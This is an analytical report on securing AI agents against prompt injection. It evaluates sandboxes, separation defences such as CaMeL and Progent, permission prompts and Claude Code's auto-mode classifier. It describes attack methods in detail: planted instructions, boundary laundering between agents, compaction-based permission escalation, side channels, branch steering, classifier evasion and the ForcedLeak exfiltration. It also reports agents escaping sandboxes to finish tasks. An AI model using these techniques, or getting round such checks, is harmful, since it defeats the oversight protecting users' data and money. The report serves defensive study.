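Standard components are only a partial defence, because every useful sandbox needs openings for files and connections, and someone has to decide what those openings allow. Seatbelt is a standard component, yet Antigravity's profile for it was too permissive. A developer can buy a well-tested hypervisor but still has to write the rules for a particular agent, and most of the known failures occurred in such rules. Standard components may also have looked strong because researchers had easier ways to get past the sandbox. The engineers mention that Claude models have sometimes escaped a sandbox to finish a task. In July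 2026, agents under test at OpenAI got past their isolation through shared infrastructure.

### What security software cannot see

Many companies install endpoint detection software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. It cannot monitor activity inside Cowork's local virtual machine, which appears as a single hypervisor process.

Anthropic lets administrators export event logs from Cowork, but its engineers concede that reading logs afterwards is not the same as live monitoring. They also write that when a planted instruction leads an agent to send data through an approved service, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

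A process sandbox on the user's ordinary system gives a hostile program more of the host's kernel to attack, but it leaves the agent's commands visible to the detection software. Even with that visibility, Cohen and colleagues point out, when an editor runs a file the agent wrote, monitoring tools usually keep no record connecting these two trusted programs on the same computer. A company with a legal duty to detect breaches may reasonably choose the process sandbox anyway, or put monitoring software inside the virtual machine and accept that an attacker who controls the machine could disable it.

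### How to tell whether isolation is enough

A company could test its sandbox without measuring how well the model resists injection. It would give a skilled tester control of everything inside the sandbox, full knowledge of the design, and the same files, network rules and credentials the agent will have. It would also put a marked dummy secret in every place the agent can read. The tester would then try to send a secret to an account outside the company or make code run on the host. Before the test ended, a developer would open the finished project in the usual editor with the usual extensions, because several of Pillar's attacks took effect only at that point.

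If the tester fails despite serious effort, isolation is probably enough for that use, as long as the agent's permitted actions can't do serious harm. But one failed attempt can't rule out an unknown flaw in the hypervisor. The company would also need to repeat the test after each update and try some forbidden connections directly, because the bug that turned "block everything" into "allow everything" would not have shown in the settings.

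An agent that analyses files in a temporary machine with no network connection has a good chance of passing, as long as people read its results and do not run them. A coding agent that can download packages from one public library might pass if the proxy prevents uploads and the company reviews the code before using it elsewhere. The studio's assistant could not pass with its current permissions, because an attacker could misuse its payment and mail tools without escaping a sandbox.

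## What does separation cost, and has it been tested hard enough?

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are meant to protect tools like the studio's payment and mail functions. CaMeL and FIDES check where a value came from, and Progent checks whether the task calls for the action. CaMeL and Progent report that almost no attacks succeed. But much of their evidence comes from one benchmark with a fixed set of attacks, and later studies in harder settings report greater drawbacks and some new ways past the defenses.

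### AgentDojo and the published results

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark whose lead author also led the work on CaMeL, gives an agent simulated tools for office work, banking, Slack and travel booking. It has 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). In one case, the user asks how many appointments they have on 15 May, and a calendar entry contains an instruction to email a security code to a stranger first. Pairing each task with every attacker goal for the same set of tools gives 949 cases, or 629 in a version with fewer goals for office work. The attack success rate is the share of these cases in which the attack succeeds. The benchmark also records how many user tasks the agent completes.

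Narisetty and colleagues collect the published results. With CaMeL, an agent running on OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench.

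A loss of seven percentage points is modest, but AgentDojo probably understates it. Xiang and colleagues found that few of its tasks require an agent to change its plan. Kravchenko and colleagues add that its tasks are short and end with a single goal, so they don't show whether an agent can continue working after it has read something untrusted.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a larger loss of performance on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work in which one agent delegates to several others. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Most failures occurred because CaMeL fixes its program in advance, so it can't add a step when a result shows that one is needed. In several runs, an agent that couldn't find data for the requested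 period returned data for a nearby one, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch.

The smaller loss on stronger models suggests that the loss will shrink as models improve. However, AgentDojo is of little use for measuring how much security such models gain from separation. In a multi-agent version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks with no defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the attacks may simply be too weak, since participants in a large public competition broke every frontier model included. Kravchenko and colleagues left AgentDojo out of their evaluation partly because a defence cannot lower an attack success rate that is already zero.

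### Attacks fixed in advance

Narisetty and colleagues' main objection, published in June 2026, is that designers mostly tested these systems on attacks written before the systems existed. Filters and trained models had also looked strong in such tests until Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve of them adaptively. Narisetty and colleagues accept that a fixed program may be a harder target than a classifier, because the attacker must reach the goal through calls that the policy allows. But they found no standard, independent test of this. The closest was by Progent's own designers, who attacked the model that updates its rules and reported attack success rates of 0.5–4.2%.

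Narisetty and colleagues then ran their own small test, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules. They took the first eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo suites and ran everything three times. Their adaptive attack described the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already authorised, hoping the rule-writing model would permit it.

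| Suite | Attack success, undefended | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, undefended / Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% / 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% / 20.8% |
| Office work | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% / 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% / 27.1% |

An adaptive attack that does worse than the standard one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They tried only one template on one weak model, and they didn't test an attack that used only calls Progent already allowed. The 2.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well a capable attacker would do. They state these limits plainly, but they also work for a company that builds security tools on this approach.

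In this test, Progent needed about 15 times as many model calls, and the agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks. Ma and colleagues found an even larger drop in completed tasks when they tried Progent with GPT-4o-mini. A stronger model would probably write better rules, so neither result settles how large these effects would be for a company using a current model.

*AutoDojo* (2026) is a better test of the attacker's side because its attacks adapt. Its software rewrites injections for a particular agent and defence, using only whether earlier attempts succeeded. Within a small number of attempts, the rewritten injections beat many defences more often than fixed injections did. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) cites *AutoDojo*'s finding that defences enforced outside the model were the most robust. This is some support for separation against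 an attacker who adapts.

But the defences worked best when the user's request specified exactly what to do. Attacks succeeded much more often when the request left a value or an action to be determined by content the attacker could reach. The studio owner's request has this weakness, because "pay the printer's invoice" leaves the amount, and perhaps the account, to be read from the mailbox.

### Terminals, screens and changing tasks

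AgentDojo's tools have narrow functions, such as sending a message or making a payment, so rules about individual calls suit them. *AgentDyn* (2026) retests CaMeL and Progent on open-ended tasks that change as the agent works. According to Narisetty and colleagues, *AgentDyn* found that policies were difficult to assign and that defences blocked too much legitimate work.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested terminal agents that fixed bugs, installed software and deployed systems using a single tool, which runs any shell command. The benchmark has 40 tasks and 56 attacks, hidden in places such as source files, settings and program output. Across 19 undefended models, a judging model classified the agent as compromised in 19.6% of runs on average.

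They also tested Progent and a "CaMeL-style" control on five models, with 200 task-attack pairs for each combination. The table shows the share of runs the judge marked as compromised and the share of user tasks completed.

| Model | Compromised: undefended / CaMeL-style / Progent | Completed: undefended / CaMeL-style / Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3% / 31.5% / 35.0% | 48.5% / 41.5% / 43.5% |
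| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7% / 31.9% / 30.5% | 23.6% / 25.0% / 6.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5% / 43.0% / 43.0% | 54.0% / 31.5% / 17.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5% / 55.2% / 63.5% | 71.5% / 64.5% / 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% / 9.2% / 27.1% | Not recorded |

Neither control clearly reduced attacks on any model. The only change too large to be chance was the rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6 under Progent. That rise is hard to interpret, because Nguyen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's low undefended rate in their main results to runs that hit a cost limit and stopped early. Meta SecAlign, which trains the model instead, cut the attack rate from 29.6% to 7.8% on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. But those attacks were fixed, and Nasr and colleagues had already broken Meta SecAlign with adaptive ones.

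The result is weaker evidence about CaMeL and Progent than it appears from the table, because Nguyen and colleagues built their own versions of both controls. Their CaMeL-style version is a gate that checks shell commands against rules derived from the user's request, and it lacks CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. They say their conclusion doesn't extend to every version of either system.

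Their measure may also understate how well any gate works. The judge counts a run as compromised if the agent starts to follow the planted instruction, even if it doesn't complete it. A gate acts after the model has started to obey, so a run could count as compromised even if the gate prevented the harm.

A more serious difficulty would remain even with faithful copies of both systems, because some of the attacks ask for edits that a coding agent often has good reason to make. For example, they ask it to add a debugging option or pin a library to a particular version, which happens to be vulnerable. A rule that lets the agent edit the project's settings also allows these changes. To block them, someone would have to write rules about the content of each file.

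Agents that operate a screen face a similar problem, since a click can do almost anything and the agent usually has to look at the screen before choosing where to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies CaMeL's approach to such agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite it for the idea of branch steering, in which untrusted data cannot add a step to the plan but can determine which of the planned steps the agent takes. For example, a plan might be to book one hotel, or a more expensive one if the first is full. Whoever controls the first hotel's page can trigger the second booking by displaying "no rooms", without giving the agent any instruction.

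### Text that gains trust on the way

Labels help only while they stay attached to the text. In one demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications on Slack. The coordinator used one agent to read the database, where an attacker had planted an instruction, and another to send messages. All three agents ran CaMeL.

1. The database agent returned the records, including the instruction. Neither its planning model nor the coordinator's saw the text, so both followed their original plans.
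2. The coordinator put the summary into a request to the messaging agent: send this to Julie.
3. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model therefore read the attacker's instruction as trusted text, and wrote a program that also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

Each agent had followed its own rules. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, and prove that it can happen in any such hierarchy with more than one agent and an untrusted source, as long as users can make fairly general requests. To prevent it, they split each message between agents into an instruction, which must not depend on any tool's output, and data, which the receiving agent's planning model never sees.

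On the paper's version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with the two-part messages. The attacks were not written to exploit the flaw, so an attacker who knew how the agents passed messages would presumably do much better than 0.2%. The tests also included no policies on what data each tool could receive, so they covered only whether an attacker could change the plan.

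A single agent can also make untrusted text look like the user's if its session is long enough. When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can read at once, the software has a model summarise the earlier part, a step called compaction. In all 1,108 automatic compactions that Fei and colleagues recorded in Claude Code and Codex, the summary went into the conversation as a message from the user. A system that derives permissions from the user's latest message would therefore treat the summary as the user's own words.

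Fei and colleagues show the effect with Progent. A user asks about their spending in March, and a planted transaction record contains an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocks the payment because answering the question doesn't require one. The summary produced during compaction then lists the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent's rule-writing model permits it. With GPT-4o-mini writing the summaries, attacks succeeded after compaction in 31 of 100 cases with Progent and 33 without it.

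Claude Code and Codex don't use Progent, so this doesn't show that they have the same flaw. Fei and colleagues had also changed Progent to write new rules for every request, whereas its designers' integrations write them once per session. They had good reason to, because the agent completed a second task in 7 of 60 sessions with a single set of rules, compared with 41 of 60 with new rules for each request.

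Better summarising models solve only part of the problem. They usually flagged planted instructions as suspicious, but rarely flagged a false account number presented as ordinary information. In one test, the user had said whom to pay, but an attacker's notice gave a different account. Rules derived from the user's own messages never allowed payment to the attacker's account, while rules derived from the summary allowed it in 91% of cases with one rule-writing model and 59% with another.

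Fei and colleagues therefore give the agent and the rule-writing model different texts. The software attaches a cryptographic tag to each user message when it arrives and copies the tagged messages unchanged across every compaction. The agent still reads the summary, but the rule-writing model reads only the tagged messages. If one is missing, altered or out of order, the agent gets no permissions. No attack succeeded in 40 attacked runs with this design, and eight adaptive attacks also failed.

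### What correct labels still let through

Even with every label in place, information can leak through side channels. FIDES, for example, does not rule out inferences from an agent's actions. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers demonstrated two side-channel leaks against their own system. One uses indirect dependencies. If a program opens a web page once for each unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many invoices are unpaid, even though the program never sent that private number. The other uses errors. If planted text makes the program fail only when a private file contains a certain word, anyone who can see whether the next step happens learns whether the file contains that word.

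Labels can also miss a dependency inside the program. Consider these lines:

```
urgent = False
if "final notice" in email:
    urgent = True
```

If the email lacks the phrase, the last line never runs and `urgent` may keep its trusted label, even though the email's writer still determined its value. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their system inherits this weakness from CaMeL's interpreter. Tracking every such dependency would fix it, but would also make more values untrusted and the interpreter harder to verify.

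False information is a more basic problem. The planted invoice for £8,140 could get through CaMeL because nothing distinguished its amount from the real one. Fei and colleagues prove a limit on any system that judges text without knowing who wrote it. Suppose a document supplies an account number, and write

- $p_L$ for the probability that the system allows a payment to that account when a legitimate source wrote the document;
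- $p_A$ for the same probability when an attacker wrote it;
- $P_L$ and $P_A$ for the probability distributions of everything the system reads in the two cases.

Then

$$p_L - p_A \le \mathrm{TV}(P_L, P_A),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

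If the attacker's notices are hard to tell from the printer's, with a distance of 0.2 between the two, a system that accepts 90% of the real ones must accept at least 70% of the false ones. If the imitation is perfect, the system accepts both equally often. The proof doesn't depend on how the system works, so it covers trained models and scanners as well as Progent's rules. A system can do better only with information from outside the text, such as the authenticated email that ROPE requires.

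Nor does separation prevent misleading summaries, a harm that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude from its aims.

### Recovering some of the lost usefulness

When a call fails a check, APPA, a design by Kravchenko and colleagues, searches for permitted ways to continue and reports them to the agent. These include getting approval for a single call, using a temporary branch, completing a missing earlier step, and passing the data through an approved cleaning program.

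When a company adds tools gradually, APPA also treats results from tools that nobody has labelled as unknown, whereas the deployed form of FIDES would trust them. The agent can keep using such a result until a sensitive call depends on it. APPA then blocks the call if it has no approved way to determine the label.

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with three models on two benchmarks: AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks, and Bench-Corp, which has 20 longer office scenarios they wrote themselves. In half the runs, they prompted the agent to follow instructions it found in documents, which reduces the risk of crediting APPA with the model's own caution. No attack succeeded in the 1,320 runs with APPA. Agents completed 64–77% of tasks on AgentThreatBench and 87–91% on Bench-Corp, depending on the model and prompt. With permissive rules on Bench-Corp, agents completed 90–92.5% of tasks,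 but 30–39.5% of attacks succeeded.

The suggested remedies and branches account for most of this usefulness. One model's completion rate on Bench-Corp fell to 35% without the remedies and to 56.5% without branches. No attacks succeeded in either case. This is good evidence that much of the usefulness lost through separation is lost because a blocked agent has no other way to complete its task.

The security result is less conclusive, because the 1,320 runs repeat 44 task designs and nobody adapted the attacks to APPA. Kravchenko and colleagues compare APPA favourably with FIDES, but they wrote the FIDES policies themselves and left out several kinds of rule that Bench-Corp tests.

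### A test that could settle more

These systems are supposed to stay secure even if an attacker controls the model, so testers could write the model's outputs themselves instead of searching for injections that produce them. They would write the answers of CaMeL's quarantined model, or the tool calls that an agent proposes to Progent. This would keep the model's own resistance to injections from making a weak defence look strong. Testers could then run a second round with ordinary injections and a current model to measure how much the defence adds in practice.

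A hard enough test of separation would need policies written beforehand by people who don't know the attacks. The tasks should include vague requests, terminal work, several cooperating agents and sessions long enough to trigger context compaction. Narisetty and colleagues' proposed protocol adds forged labels, attempts to trick the user into vouching for data, and searches for side channels. Testers would judge success by what changed in the accounts, files and mailboxes, including changes that the policy allowed but the user would not have wanted.

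If attackers who controlled the model caused almost no such harm, and agents completed nearly as many tasks as undefended ones, there would be a strong case for relying on separation when the other layers fail. Harm through permitted calls would suggest a fault in the policies, while harm through lost labels would suggest a fault in software that developers can repair. The testers would also need to count how often each system asked the user a question, because a system that asked about every payment and email could have no unauthorised actions while leaving every decision to the studio's owner.

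## Can a person or a second model be relied on to approve actions?

A permission prompt requires a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. CaMeL, Progent and Meta's Rule of Two all leave the decision to a person when their rules can't settle a case, such as when the studio's assistant tries to pay an account that isn't on the supplier list. The prompt protects the studio only if the owner reads the request and can tell what is wrong with it. People who answer many such requests tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Some companies now use a second model to answer most of the requests.

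### What people do with permission prompts

Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A later count, published in August 2026, put the figure at 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click by reflex. The figure alone is weak evidence of that, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user might approve just as many. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before it starts work. They therefore don't approve everything, though a developer may reject a plan only because it describes the wrong feature.

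Users' settings are better evidence. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic counts 5% who allow any command, and another 43% whose rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. It was 70% among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't. But developers who inspected diffs, which list changes line by line, less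 often approved several of the riskiest types of action without close review. The respondents were describing their own habits and weren't a representative sample.

Many approval prompts show too little for even a careful person to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces 105 of 290 reports about agents and files partly to problems with user review. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

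### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions in Claude Code, has a second model review many of the actions that users used to approve. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives the order of decisions:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which may forbid an action, allow it or require a prompt. It suspends rules so broad that they would allow almost any command.
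2. It allows most actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, except for a list of protected files.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands, to the second model, called the classifier.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, Claude receives the reason and can look for another way to do the job.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the results of those calls so that text planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. It also removes the agent's commentary, which might persuade the classifier to approve a bad action. Suppose a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to some address "for validation", and the agent tries to. The classifier receives the attempted call but not the file's instruction, and the user's messages contain no such request.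 When Anthropic left the removed text in, the classifier was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

The classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that a project can include. A stranger's repository may contain one, so the classifier can presumably still read some text that an attacker wrote. Anthropic does prevent a repository from using its own settings files to add rules to the classifier.

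If the agent cancels a job whose number the user never mentioned, a classifier that doesn't see the results can't distinguish a number returned by a query from one the agent made up. Like a user-instruction classifier, it would catch the studio's forwarded payroll email much more easily than the £1,840 payment.

To save time, the classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. The second reasons at length, but only about the actions the first has flagged. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4% of them.

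The user can't override the built-in hard rule against data exfiltration, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service, without leaving auto mode or running the command personally. This rule might have stopped the credential theft in Anthropic's internal exercise, where the request came from the user. Most other rules, including those against mass deletion and force-pushing (overwriting a shared history of the code), are soft, which means the user can override them by naming the exact action. For example, the user can authorise a force-push by saying "force-push this branch", but not by saying "clean up the repo".

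These boundaries can be lost if the text that states them is removed. An administrator who replaces the list of hard rules and forgets the keyword for the defaults also discards the built-in defaults. If a user says "don't push", the classifier enforces that instruction by rereading the conversation, so compaction can remove it. For users who need a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that is applied before the classifier.

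After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission prompts again. Approving the pending action switches auto mode back on. If no user was present, an earlier version ended the run at this point to stop an agent that kept trying to get a forbidden result. According to the current documentation, Claude now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This may give a hijacked agent more attempts.

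An agent can also delegate work to a subagent, which receives the request as if a user had written it. Peters-Gill and colleagues exploited this in their attack on cooperating agents. The classifier therefore checks the task before the main agent hands it over, then each of the subagent's actions, and then its report. If the report looks suspicious, the main agent still receives it, with a warning attached.

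### People and auto mode on the same commands

For its August 2026 comparison, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them.

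Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the counts.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If both had reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have stopped

$$\frac{937 + 6}{1{,}053} \approx 89.6\%.$$

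The person would have added about half a percentage point. If the testers and the model made their mistakes independently, the testers should have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. They refused six, so the commands that the model wrongly allowed seem to have been harder for people to judge too.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the testers' failure, because they approved about five out of six dangerous commands even at the start.

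The 13.6% rate may not hold for people in general, because Anthropic was testing its own product, the task was artificial, and the testers had none of their own files at stake. The comparison also doesn't count safe commands that were wrongly blocked, so a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He wants more independent confirmation, including of the Trajectory Labs results.

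Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked those seven 59.6% of the time.

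Yan's study used only 18 prompts, written in plain language, and more than a third concerned something out of bounds, so participants had good reason to stay alert. The study also involved no attacker. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm their flight.

A second group got help from a model, which allowed eight actions itself and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that were out of bounds. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. A third group first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They mostly chose "ask me", and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions they were asked about. This group blocked the least overall, although Yan recruited some of its members later and without random assignment. Participants in all three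 groups felt well in control.

Asking a user to approve more actions can make an agent less safe if the user tires. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modelling a reviewer who tires, without testing real people. The testers' rates show how it could happen. Suppose one system asks only about a few risky actions, which include 90% of the harmful ones, and its user is alert enough to refuse 17% of the harmful actions they see. That stops about 15% of all harmful actions. If another system asks about every action and its tired user refuses only 5% of the harmful ones, it stops 5%.

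### What a reviewing model misses

The classifier is itself a language model, and when Anthropic tested an early version on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what a user wanted, it allowed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action.

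Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on tasks that deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because its classifier doesn't review edits inside the project, which made up over a third of all the actions that changed something. When an agent lacked the usual command for a job, it often got the same result by editing a file. Among the actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues chose hard cases on purpose, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, and Anthropic has since moved the classifier to a newer model. But the lack of review for project files matters beyond this test, because many of the sandbox escapes Pillar Security found began with a file in the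 project folder.

False alarms may also teach users to approve every action the classifier blocks. Suppose ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous and the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's early tests. It would block about 40 harmless actions and eight dangerous ones, so a user who reviews the blocks would find that five out of six were unnecessary.

In August 2026, Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode. The user asked only for a summary of a website, but the attacker's code ended up running on the machine. Adlam reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode* that each variant of the attack worked in three or four of five runs, and that Anthropic treated the report as informative because it regards the classifier as a best-effort measure. Five runs per variant show that the attack is possible, but they don't establish how often it would succeed elsewhere.

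The demonstration is a problem for any reviewer that compares actions with the user's wishes. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) accepts a reader's point that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, since the model never followed a planted instruction. Each step looked like a reasonable way to finish the summary, and the harm came from the files around the agent. In a few runs Claude noticed the hostile program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it.

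### Google's layers around Gemini

Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, from November 2026, describes a design with five layers, two of which are reviewing models. In its example, a user asks Gemini to find out why their electricity bill is $389, using the supplier's website and old bills in their email.

1. Gemini works in a microVM on Google's servers.
2. Filters scan emails and web pages for injections before the planning model reads them. Fixed rules outside the model restrict which links Gemini may open.
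3. Gemini writes a script to analyse the bills. A component called Policy Guardian inspects the script, along with any shell command or file edit, before it runs. Fixed rules clear the routine cases, and a model compares the rest with the user's request and the session so far. Policy Guardian can block a step, suggest a safer one or ask the user.
4. If the user later wants a cheaper tariff, the Action Safety Agent checks the change before Gemini submits it. This is another model, placed between the planner and outside websites and tools. It compares the original request, the steps taken and the exact details of the action. For a high-impact action it asks the user to confirm, even if the user has already chosen "Always allow" for that site.
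5. When Gemini reaches a sign-in page, it hands the live browser to the user, who signs in and hands it back. Google calls this user takeover.

The microVM limits the damage if Policy Guardian approves a bad script, but not if the Action Safety Agent approves a bad payment. For actions like payments, Gemini depends on the filters, the reviewing model and the user's confirmation. Google admits that the filters don't catch everything. It tries to keep the user's confirmation meaningful by not asking for it during routine research.

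User takeover keeps the password away from the model, but Gemini then continues in a logged-in browser, so the account is less protected than the password. Google says its security teams attacked the whole system before launch, but it does not report how often the attacks succeeded, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes.

### Review inside a sandbox

Rehberger advises running unattended agents in a container, virtual machine or operating-system sandbox, restricting their network access, and keeping personal files and credentials out of reach. Willison endorses this advice. Adlam points out that an approval doesn't record what the approved command could access. If a reviewer misses one dangerous command in nine, as auto mode did in the tester study, that command can do much more damage beside the developer's SSH keys than in a temporary machine that holds only the project.

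Isolation also reduces how often a person is asked to approve an action. *Aegis OS* (2026), which proposes a runtime for coding agents, reports an experiment with 28,087 tool calls. With a typical list of pre-approved commands, 28.5% of the calls still triggered approval prompts. Running the agent in an isolated copy of the project reduced this to about 5%. Anthropic reported a similar effect from Claude Code's sandbox.

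Claude Code can combine a classifier with a sandbox. According to Anthropic, the agent lists the hosts a sandboxed command needs, and the classifier reviews that list along with the command. If the classifier approves, the sandbox opens those hosts for that command only. The classifier can still approve the wrong host, but the sandbox will block the command from contacting any host that wasn't approved.

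No sandbox covers the studio's payments, so either a reviewer has to be reliable enough to approve them or fixed rules have to make most of the decisions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice is hard to reconcile with a study in which people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, unless the requests are rare and easy to understand. The studio could arrange that by using the supplier list and the £2,000 cap to decide ordinary payments. The owner would then be prompted only for exceptions, such as a payment to a new account, and the software could show that the studio has never paid this account and that its number came from an email that arrived today.

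## Can safeguards be added after release?

A retrofit is a safeguard that people add to a system already in use without rebuilding it. The studio's supplier list and £2,000 cap would be easy to retrofit, because they sit between the model and the payment tool and change neither. CaMeL would be much harder to add, because someone would have to replace the part of the assistant that plans its work. Security specialists disagree about how much retrofits can achieve.

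### The dispute over added-on security

In *AI Security will be Bolted On*, Grossman (2026) argues that every kind of computer security has been added partly after the technology was already in use. Nobody foresaw SQL injection when databases were new, or cross-site scripting, in which a web page runs code that a stranger put there. People discovered these attacks while using the technology, often after it had spread. Grossman thinks AI developers will likewise have to guess at safeguards and learn from research and real breaches which guesses were wrong. Because budgets are limited, he would spend most on the places where an AI system can act, reach sensitive data or set off other systems.

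Companies may have to wait until after release to guard against attacks that nobody has thought of, but they had warning of prompt injection. Willison named it in 2022, and Greshake and colleagues forecast hostile emails to AI assistants in 2023. Companies that later connected agents to mailboxes knew to expect this kind of attack, even though they couldn't know which message would work.

People who want security designed in from the start object that later fixes tend to close one route of attack without removing the cause. In the strongest version of this argument, Narisetty and colleagues review earlier cases in which programs confused data with commands and conclude that "detection failed and structure won" each time.

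The ForcedLeak attack, described in an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, shows how a narrow fix can leave an agent vulnerable. Researchers at the security company Noma, who disclosed the attack in September 2025, hid instructions in a web form for sales enquiries, which fed into a customer database run on Salesforce's Agentforce platform. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but its registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. Removing the domain from the list would block that route, but the agent could still obey instructions hidden in a form, and another attacker could look for a different way to send the data out.

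The same article warns against waiting for proof of harm, because each day without an incident makes the next risky connection feel safer, whether or not it is.

### What happened with SQL and the web

Parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection, came late, but programmers could still add them to existing programs one query at a time. Each converted query was then permanently protected from injection.

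Websites had a similar experience with cross-site scripting. One remedy was to encode strangers' text so that browsers would display it instead of running it. Another was a content security policy, which a website sends with a page to list where the page may load scripts from. A browser that enforces the list will refuse a script from anywhere else, even if an attacker has inserted a reference to it.

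The timing of these remedies supports Grossman, but their method supports his opponents, because they change what input can do instead of trying to recognise hostile input. A late fix can therefore be thorough, and a retrofit should be judged by whether it changes the structure of the system or only adds another known attack to a list.

Even structural fixes may need further fixes later. When operating systems adopted the rule that memory may be writable or executable but not both, attackers turned to return-oriented programming, which strings together pieces of code the program already contains. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* still treats the memory rule as foundational, while Grossman lists return-oriented programming among the attacks nobody had anticipated.

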